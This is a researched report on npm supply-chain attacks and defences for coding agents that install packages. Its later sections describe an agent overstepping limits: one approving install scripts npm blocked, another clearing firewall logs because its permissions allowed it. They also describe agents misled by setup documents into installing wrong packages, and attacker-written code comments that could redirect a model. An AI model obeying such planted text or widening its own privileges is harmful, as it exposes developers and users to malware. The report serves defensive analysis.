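An attacker who takes over a project's release process can publish malicious versions without faking anything. On 28 August 2026 someone took over the release process of openapi-react-query-codegen, a tool that generates code for web applications and has about 150,000 weekly downloads. *Mini Shai-Hulud hits openapi-react-query-codegen* (2026) reports that ten malicious versions appeared on npm between 20:00 and 20:21 UTC, and eight contained a program that looked for passwords and keys.

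According to *openapi-react-query-codegen compromised through an exposed npm publishing workflow* (Sharma, 2026), an account by the security company StepSecurity, the project's release workflow accepted publishing requests from anyone who took part in a pull request. The workflow then used the code from that pull request, so a stranger could submit code and have it published. The attacker did this without a stolen password or token.

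All ten malicious versions had valid provenance (Socket, *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack*, 2026). The provenance was accurate because the project's own workflow had published them, so pnpm's rule would presumably have accepted them. A one-day cooldown would have worked better, because they were online for only about three hours (Wiz, 2026).

Attackers published malicious releases with provenance at least three times in four months. Runtime Verification's *What the TanStack npm compromise tells us about software trust* (2026) points out that the malicious TanStack releases in May looked legitimate to npm, with signatures and provenance. In July a flawed workflow let an attacker add unauthorised changes to AsyncAPI, a set of tools for describing how programs exchange messages. The project's release workflow published the changes with valid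 provenance, according to Microsoft (2026). Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) reports a case involving another package in September.

Santos-Grueiro found 119 malicious versions published through a project's own trusted publisher, about 3% of the 4,229 in the npm count. That share could grow as projects replace tokens with trusted publishing, because attackers will find fewer tokens to steal and may target the publishing workflows instead.

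npm's staged publishing addresses this weakness, because the maintainer who approves a release usually knows whether anyone on the project meant to publish it, which outsiders can't tell from the provenance. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) recommends that workflows be able only to stage a release, and since 3 September a newly registered workflow can't publish directly unless the maintainers allow it. Workflows registered earlier keep their old permissions. With staging, the ten openapi-react-query-codegen versions would have waited for an approval that the maintainers had no reason to give.

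### When npm trusted a repository's name

Trusted publishing also depends on npm identifying the right repository. The flaw that exposed more than 1,500 packages arose because npm identified each repository by its name. GitHub gives every repository a number that stays the same when the owner renames or transfers it, but npm did not check that number. Zorz explains that if a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted a repository, somebody else could claim the old name and gain the right to publish the package.

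The security company Bloom demonstrated this on its own package. The release had valid provenance naming the impostor's repository, which had taken over the old name, so a user who checked would have seen the name they expected.

Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June 2026, and GitHub announced a fix on 2 October. npm now ties a new registration to the repository's permanent identity when the project first publishes through it, and the registration expires if the project doesn't publish within two days. GitHub's statement doesn't make clear whether this also protects projects that published before the change. Nobody knows whether an attacker used the flaw. The exposed packages had just over a million downloads a month in total, or several hundred each on average, so most were obscure.

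### A language model that reads the changes

Checking the new code might have revealed the openapi-react-query-codegen attack, but checking publication records would not have. A few days before the axios attack, Joe Desimone of Elastic built a monitor that reads the code changes in new releases. In *How we caught the Axios supply chain attack*, Desimone (2026) describes it as a proof of concept that he built in an afternoon.

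The monitor watches npm and PyPI for new releases of the 15,000 most downloaded packages. It downloads the old and new versions without installing them, lists the differences and asks a language model whether they look malicious. Desimone used Cursor's coding agent for this step, in a mode that lets it read files but not change them. If the answer is yes, the monitor sends Desimone a message.

| Time (UTC for 31 March) | Event |
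|---|---|
| Friday 27 March | Desimone builds the monitor and tests it on telnyx, a Python package that attackers had compromised that day |
| The weekend | The monitor reads new releases and raises no alarms |
| 31 March, 00:21 | The attacker publishes axios 1.14.1 |
| About 01:00 | The attacker publishes axios 0.30.4, and the monitor later flags it |
| By 01:46 | Elastic has warned the public |
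| 03:15 | npm removes both versions, by the maintainer's account |

The monitor flagged 0.30.4 within about 45 minutes, part of which Desimone spent checking whether the alarm was real. This was still too slow for many users. When Desimone contacted Elastic's own security team, it was already investigating an infected machine, and it learned the source of the infection from the monitor's message.

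Getting npm to act took longer than finding the malware. Desimone's email to npm's security address bounced, and the security portal returned an error. Desimone then posted on social media and opened a report on the axios project's page. npm removed the releases about an hour and a half after the public warning. Faster detection would have helped less than usual here, unless the detector could have blocked the release without waiting for npm.

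Desimone saw no false alarms, which is unusual for a security tool. The monitor had to handle dozens of releases an hour, and at 24 an hour it would have read about 1,700 in three days. However, Desimone had told the model to report a release only when it was highly confident, which probably made it miss more malicious ones. Nobody checked whether the releases it passed contained malware, and its only test before axios was the telnyx release, which Desimone had also used to write the instructions. Catching the axios release therefore shows that the method can work, but its success rate is unknown.

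### How accurate malware detectors are

A larger study, *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), measured the error rates of 11 detectors, some in several versions, on 6,420 malicious npm package versions and 7,288 popular packages with no known malware. The table lists five of the results to show their range. Its last column is calculated from the study's published counts and precision figures.

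| Detector | How it decides | Malicious versions caught | Genuine packages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, without running the code | Looks for any sensitive operation, such as running a command | 98.7% | 85.5% |
| IntelGuard | A language model compares the code with known malware | 93.8% | 1.5% |
| GuardDog | Looks for suspicious patterns, such as private data flowing to the network | 89.9% | 2.5% |
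| SAP, decision tree | Learned statistical features of earlier malware | 65.6% | 0.1% |
| SocketAI | A language model judges the code by itself | 44.4% | 0.7% |

Malicious and genuine packages are hard to tell apart because they do many of the same things. A build tool may run commands during installation, and a login library has to handle passwords. Packj flags nearly anything capable of harm, so it catches almost all the malware but also flags most of the popular packages. Tools that flag a package only when it shows signs of harmful intent miss more malware. In about a fifth of the malicious versions, the whole attack was in the install script, so a tool that examines only the package's JavaScript code would miss it.

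IntelGuard caught 49 percentage points more of the malware than SocketAI, although both used GPT-4.1 mini. IntelGuard gives the model similar known cases, which it finds by searching a collection built from more than 8,000 security reports. SocketAI has the model judge the code and then challenge its own conclusions, which often led it to clear code it had correctly flagged as suspicious. SocketAI also examined only 20 files per package. Guo and colleagues had to rebuild SocketAI from its published description, so the original may perform better. Newer models probably also improve detection, but the comparison suggests that the information a model receives matters a great deal.

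GuardDog's score may be slightly too high. When Guo and colleagues checked that their samples were malicious, they used GuardDog and another of the tested tools to find the suspicious code, so they may have discarded some malware that both tools missed.

Detectors can also become outdated. The SAP decision tree caught 87% of malware from 2021 but only 39% of malware from 2023. Attackers had switched to short, plain code that looked more like ordinary packages, so the features SAP had learned no longer distinguished the two. IntelGuard caught more than 91% in every period from 2021 onwards.

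About 80% of the malware was not disguised. Guo and colleagues attribute this to npm not scanning packages before publication, which allowed simple attacks to work. They collected their samples before npm introduced such a scan. If attackers respond to it by disguising their code, the checks may detect less malware than these rates suggest.

### Why false alarms matter

Nearly half of the packages in the study were malicious, but in practice, nearly all releases are genuine. GitHub says people publish more than 30,000 packages a day on npm. Suppose 100 of them are malicious and IntelGuard performs as well as it did in the study. It would catch 94 of the 100 but also flag about 440 genuine releases, so more than four in five alarms would be false. The number of false alarms might be lower, because Guo and colleagues deliberately used popular packages, which tend to cause more false alarms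 than obscure ones.

Combining tools helps only if they make different mistakes. Counting a flag from either IntelGuard or a version of another detector, MalPacDetector, raised the detection rate to 97.2%. This caught about 220 more malicious versions than IntelGuard alone, but also wrongly flagged about 100 more genuine packages. Guo and colleagues suggest running a fast tool first and using a language model only on the packages that tool flags. In their test, GuardDog took 2.6 seconds per package, while SocketAI took almost two and a half minutes.

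npm now scans releases itself. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) announced in July that npm would hold each new release for a scan, which typically takes about five minutes, and then publish it, block it or send it to a person for review. A scan at this point protects everyone who installs from npm.

GitHub did not give the scan's error rates in these announcements. The malicious versions of openapi-react-query-codegen appeared a month later, so either the scan passed them or it did not yet cover every release. In *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?*, OpenSourceMalware welcomes the change but asks why an earlier scan would catch more, since GitHub's existing technology leaves hundreds of malicious packages online each day. That figure is OpenSourceMalware's own, but the objection is reasonable, because scanning earlier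 helps only with malware that the scan can recognise.

### Could an updating agent read the changes itself?

An agent that updates the dates package could download both versions, read the differences and decide whether to go ahead. Elastic's monitor already used a coding agent to read such differences. But there is little evidence that this would work in everyday updating, and there seems to be no published test in which agents read package changes before installing them. Guo and colleagues' figures come from whole packages, because the two tools on their list that compare versions of the code were not publicly available.

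The agent would have to read the changes before installing the package, in case the malware is in an install script. It would also need something to compare the code with. GPT-4.1 mini judged code well when it had examples of known malware, but badly without them. An agent in the middle of another task might do no better than SocketAI, especially if it sees only a few changed lines. At FutureSearch, Claude Code at first mistook malware that was running for a fault in its own sessions.

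The number of installs makes this harder. Bloom estimates from its customers' machines that agents install close to 350 packages a month on a developer's computer, not counting those packages' own dependencies. At IntelGuard's false alarm rate, each developer would get about five false alarms a month, while a real attack might not appear for years. Developers who have dismissed fifty false alarms may dismiss the real one too. The agent could instead skip every flagged version without asking for approval, but it would then sometimes skip a security fix.

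*npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that Bloom also blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the packages exposed by the flaw. This shows that agents do try to install such packages. The package was open to takeover, but the article does not report that anyone had put malware in it.

Reading a malicious package can be risky for an agent, because the attacker wrote the text. The attacker could add a code comment that claims the change is safe or instructs the model to do something else. In Cline's case, the agent that read strangers' messages could also run commands. Desimone's arrangement was safer because the model could only read the files and give a verdict. A coding agent could similarly pass the changes to a separate model that has no credentials and can't install anything.

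If every agent relied on the same model, they would also tend to miss the same malware, and an attacker could test a release on that model before publishing it. A registry's scan has this weakness too, but the registry has to scan each release only once for all users, so it can spend more time on each one. Agents might be more useful for showing people what they currently don't see. If the pull request for the dates package reported that 5.7.0 adds an install script and a dependency that nothing in the package uses, the booking site's maintainers would at least have a reason to inspect the release.

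## Limits on what an agent may install, run and merge

Some malicious releases will get past every waiting period and scan, so a project also needs to limit what an agent can do with them. In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from five countries published joint advice on agents (CISA, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them unrestricted access. An agent that installs packages on a developer's laptop that also holds the keys to production servers hardly meets those conditions. The agencies offer no measurements, so the case for each limit must rest on experiments and past incidents.

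### Approved registries and packages

A company can run its own registry of approved packages and prevent agents from downloading anything else. An agent then can't install a package whose name a model invented, or bait like the PromptMink packages, unless somebody has approved it. The joint guidance recommends a similar list of approved items for the tools that companies build into their agents.

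npm 12 includes a milder restriction. By default it refuses packages that come from a Git repository or a web address instead of a registry, even when another package asks for them. According to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), a package from a Git repository could previously run code even where the user had switched off install scripts.

The main drawback of an approved list is its length. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) found that the median GitHub project in its sample used 23 packages directly and 848 more through other packages, including those needed only for development. A list of only the direct dependencies would be shorter, but it would have let the malicious axios releases through because axios itself would be on it. A complete list would have blocked them, since the harmful code came from a new dependency that nobody had approved.

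But even a complete list of names would not have stopped ChainDrop, which published malicious versions of packages already in wide use. To stop that, the company would have to approve each version, and every security fix would have to wait for approval.

### Instructions and checks before installation

The easiest control is to tell the agent to be careful. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, offers sample instructions that developers can copy into the file their coding assistant reads. OpenSSF (2025) suggests telling the assistant to use popular libraries, prefer the latest stable release and avoid dependencies that "may be malicious or hallucinated". It bases this advice on expert opinion and published research, and warns that irrelevant instructions can make the code worse.

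An instruction can't give a model information it lacks. During the axios attack, a model told to avoid malicious packages had no way to know that version 1.14.1 was malicious, and advice to prefer the latest release would have led the model to choose that version. A model can also ignore an instruction. Sharma and colleagues therefore built YUL as a hook, a program that can block an action whatever the model decides.

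Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, tested both approaches with nine combinations of model and agent program. They gave the agents software projects with misleading setup documents that could steer them to unsafe packages. The agents recognised most wrong package names but often accepted an untrusted source. In 1,080 runs with wrong names, the agents tried to install the wrong package 91 times. In 68 of those cases they noticed the problem only afterwards, which is too late to stop an attack that runs during installation.

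The results also depended on the agent program used with the model. One model caught an attack in all 10 runs with one program but in only 9 of 30 with another. In a closely related test, the second program did better.

Security instructions helped only with the danger they covered. When Bagmar and Saraf told three OpenAI models to check where packages came from, the share of untrusted sources the models caught rose from zero to 93%, but they still installed a known-vulnerable version every time. In a separate test, an instruction to check versions raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusals from 2 in 10 to 10 in 10. Wang and colleagues had found that a similar instruction made no meaningful difference, perhaps because they tested many packages, while the Claude test used one well-known flaw.

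Bagmar and Saraf then wrote a hook of about 400 lines that checks a Python package's name, age, source and known flaws before Claude Code can install it. The hook caught 10 of 11 scenarios. It missed the one that required judging whether to trust the place where the package's name appeared. Every agent they tested handled that scenario without help. The models' best results also covered 10 of the 11, missing only the known-vulnerable version, so a model and a hook together could cover all 11.

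That score probably overstates how well the hook works, because Bagmar and Saraf built it for the same scenarios they tested it on. The hook also checks only one installation command, and packages can be installed in other ways. False alarms seem rare, since the hook's name and source checks flagged only 5 of the 1,000 most popular Python packages. The experiment doesn't show that agents are easier to mislead than developers, because no people attempted the same tasks.

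Forever Security says its product, which makes this kind of check, stopped Codex from installing a malicious package in real use in October. Such a check would probably have done little against the axios or LiteLLM attacks, because both packages had the right name and came from the official registry, and nobody had yet published a warning.

### Installs that obey the lockfile

A project can require agents and build servers to install exactly what the lockfile records. Any change to the lockfile then needs a separate, reviewed step. This rule would have prevented the LiteLLM infection at the unnamed company, where an agent updated the lockfile during an experiment. It would not have helped FutureSearch, because the editor plugin that downloaded LiteLLM was outside the project.

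Berkeley Lab, an American research laboratory, advises checking an agent's lockfile changes like any other code. The drawback is that an agent can't add a package mid-task without asking, and somebody has to approve a new lockfile for each security fix.

Many people recommend the simpler step of writing exact versions in the manifest instead of ranges. SecureLayer7's *Axios NPM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), for example, describes systems without strict version pinning as the ones at risk. He, Vasilescu and Kästner argue that pinning achieves little when only one project does it, because it fixes the versions of that project's direct dependencies but not of the packages they bring in.

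They tested this on 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 other GitHub projects. For five dates between September 2022 and September 2023, they reconstructed which versions npm would have chosen, first with each project's real version ranges and then with an exact version for every direct dependency. They counted the "floating" dependencies, which would accept a new release automatically and could therefore let in a malicious one. Exact versions reduced the average number of floating dependencies only from 432 to 428.

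The effect depended on project size. In the study's statistical model, using exact versions changes the logarithm of the number of floating dependencies by about −0.519 + 0.084 ln(n), where n is the number of packages the project uses, directly or indirectly. The table converts this change into percentages, except in the third row, which gives the study's reported crossover point.

| Packages in the project | Change in floating dependencies with exact versions |
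|---|---|
| 10 | −28% |
| 100 | −12% |
| 498 | None |
| 2,000 | +13% |

About a quarter of the GitHub projects were large enough for exact versions to increase the risk. Suppose the booking website also uses a calendar package, which needs version 5.7.0 or later of the dates package. If the site allows ^5.6.0, npm can install one copy, such as 5.8.1, for both. If the site requires exactly 5.6.0, npm installs that version for the site and a second, newer copy for the calendar. The second copy may bring in more packages with version ranges of their own, and if the newest release of the dates package is malicious, the second copy will still be malicious.

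Exact versions also left more old flaws in place, raising the average number of known-vulnerable dependencies from 2.13 to 2.70, assuming that nobody updated anything by hand. The study counts ways a malicious release could enter, not actual attacks. The increase in large projects is specific to npm, which can install several versions of a package side by side.

A lockfile avoids the problem because it fixes every version, including those of indirect dependencies. Only 44% of the GitHub projects in the sample stored one with their code. npm also ignores the lockfiles of a project's dependencies, so a package's maintainers can't pass the versions they locked on to its users.

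He and colleagues therefore also simulated what would happen if a few important packages used exact versions and their maintainers reviewed every update. Without these measures, an attack on one of the 1,000 most influential npm packages would affect 1.93% of all downloads on average. With 100 well-chosen packages taking part, that share fell by 30%, to about 1.35%. If npm also let those packages pass on the versions of their indirect dependencies, the share fell by 76% instead, to about 0.47%. These figures are optimistic, because the simulated reviewers recognise every malicious update and approve every good one immediately. They still suggest that careful work on 100 important packages could protect far more people than the same work in 100 ordinary projects.

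### Install scripts switched off

npm 12 runs install scripts only for packages the user has approved, and it saves the list of approved packages in the manifest. GitHub called these scripts the "single largest code-execution surface" in npm, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts by Default* (2026). The malicious axios releases used an install script to download their trojan, so a machine that blocked unapproved scripts could have installed those releases without running the trojan. Blocking these scripts would also have stopped the main route of the Nx attack and much of ChainDrop's spread.

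The restriction causes problems for packages that must compile some of their code for each computer. npm now blocks that step too, even if the package contains no explicit script, and Robert expects this to break some projects' automated builds. Project owners can fix this by approving those packages.

Coding agents routinely edit the manifest, which stores the list of approved scripts, so an agent trying to repair a failed build might approve the script that npm had blocked. A reviewer would see the change in the pull request, but only after the script had run on the agent's machine. The joint guidance says that agents should not be able to change their own privileges, which here means protecting the list with a check outside the model's control.

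Disabling npm's install scripts would not have stopped the LiteLLM malware or the altered chalk and debug packages, because none of them needed an install script.

### Isolated machines without credentials

If malicious code runs, the damage depends on what it can access. An agent can work on a temporary machine that holds no passwords or publishing tokens and can contact only the services it needs. The malware at FutureSearch would have found no server keys or database passwords to steal if the agent and its plugins had run on such a machine.

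OpenAI's axios incident shows why it helps to separate installing packages from using secrets. The malicious release ran in a workflow that could also use the company's signing certificate. According to Penligent, a security company, OpenAI thought the certificate was unlikely to have been stolen, partly because of when the malware ran and when the job received the certificate. OpenAI still had to replace it. According to OpenAI's *Axios developer tool compromise*, from 8 May macOS would block new downloads and launches of applications signed with the old certificate. If one machine had installed the packages and another had signed the finished application, the malware could not have reached the certificate, but the attacker might still have altered the application before it was signed.

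Separate machines can also still be connected through shared files. In June 2026 GitHub stopped less trusted workflows from changing temporary files that other workflows reuse. This would probably have closed the route attackers used at TanStack, and perhaps the one from Cline's agent to its release process. GitHub is also testing a firewall for automated builds. So far the firewall only records outgoing traffic, which may reveal a theft but can't prevent one.

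Isolation is inconvenient because agents often need a database or a private package to test their work, and each exception gives malicious code access to another resource. The joint guidance recommends credentials that cover only the current task and expire when it ends. Isolation also protects only the machine where the agent works. If the project merges a malicious release and publishes it, the code still reaches the live site and its customers.

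### Separate rights to propose, merge and publish

The joint guidance describes a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and can change any file on a company's devices. Someone outside the IT department asks it to apply a patch and clear the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. If its permissions had only let it install patches, it could not have cleared the logs, regardless of how the model interpreted the request.

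The booking website's agent could then propose a new version of the dates package but could not merge it or publish the site. GitHub's hosted agent already has such limits. But an agent on a laptop often uses the developer's own account, in which case the project can't restrict the agent without also restricting the developer. The guidance recommends giving every agent its own identity, which would also help investigators tell an agent's installs from a person's.

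Separating the right to merge from the rights to install and run code would have kept the malicious axios release out of the main code of the 50 projects where a bot merged it, at least until a person approved the update. But test runs could still have installed it.

Limits on publishing protect more people. According to GitHub, from around January 2027 npm tokens that skip the second login factor will only be able to submit releases for a person's approval, not publish them directly. A worm like Shai-Hulud that stole such a token could still submit releases, but they could not infect users unless the maintainer approved them. The drawback is that maintainers will no longer be able to leave publishing entirely to a program that uses one of these tokens.

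### Human approval

Official advice differs on which agent actions a person should approve. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions. In August it advised having a person "review, approve and monitor agent actions" more generally (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). Requiring more approvals gives people more chances to stop a mistake but less time for each decision.

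GitGuardian's axios count gives some indication of how carefully developers review pull requests from bots, though GitGuardian did not measure this. People apparently merged 45 of the 104 bot pull requests that no bot had merged, or 43%. In the older study, projects merged roughly 70% of Dependabot's ordinary pull requests. The lower rate for axios doesn't show that people examined the rest and rejected them, because npm removed the release within about three hours.

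Other evidence of approval by habit is also indirect. Claude Code's users approved more than 90% of its permission prompts, though most of the commands were probably safe. Bagmar and Saraf cite a 2016 experiment in which misspelled packages were installed more than 45,000 times in two weeks, which suggests that people don't check names carefully before installing. Researchers could measure approval by habit directly by adding a harmless but suspicious change to some routine updates, with the project owners' consent, and counting how many reviewers noticed.

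Even an inattentive reviewer adds a delay. If the booking site's maintainers had received the axios update overnight and approved it the next morning without reading it, npm would already have removed the malicious release. Human approval may have prevented some infections just by delaying merges overnight. A cooldown provides the same protection more reliably and without taking up anyone's time.

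Requiring approval does little more than delay updates unless reviewers have fewer of them to look at and better information about each one. Suppose a project receives ten updates a week and a careful review takes 20 minutes. Reviewing them all would take about 173 hours a year, or more than four working weeks. If software selected only the updates that add an install script or an unfamiliar dependency, and one in twenty did, reviews would take under nine hours a year. The selection would include the malicious axios releases, but it would miss attacks like the one on chalk and debug if the attacker only altered existing code.

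The joint guidance says that the people who run an agent, not the agent, should decide which of its actions need approval, based on how much harm an action could do and how easily they could reverse it. By that standard, publishing a package deserves approval more than a routine update does, because a bad release can reach thousands of projects before anyone withdraws it. The maintainer also knows whether the release was intended, whereas someone reviewing a routine update usually has little more information than the bot that proposed it.
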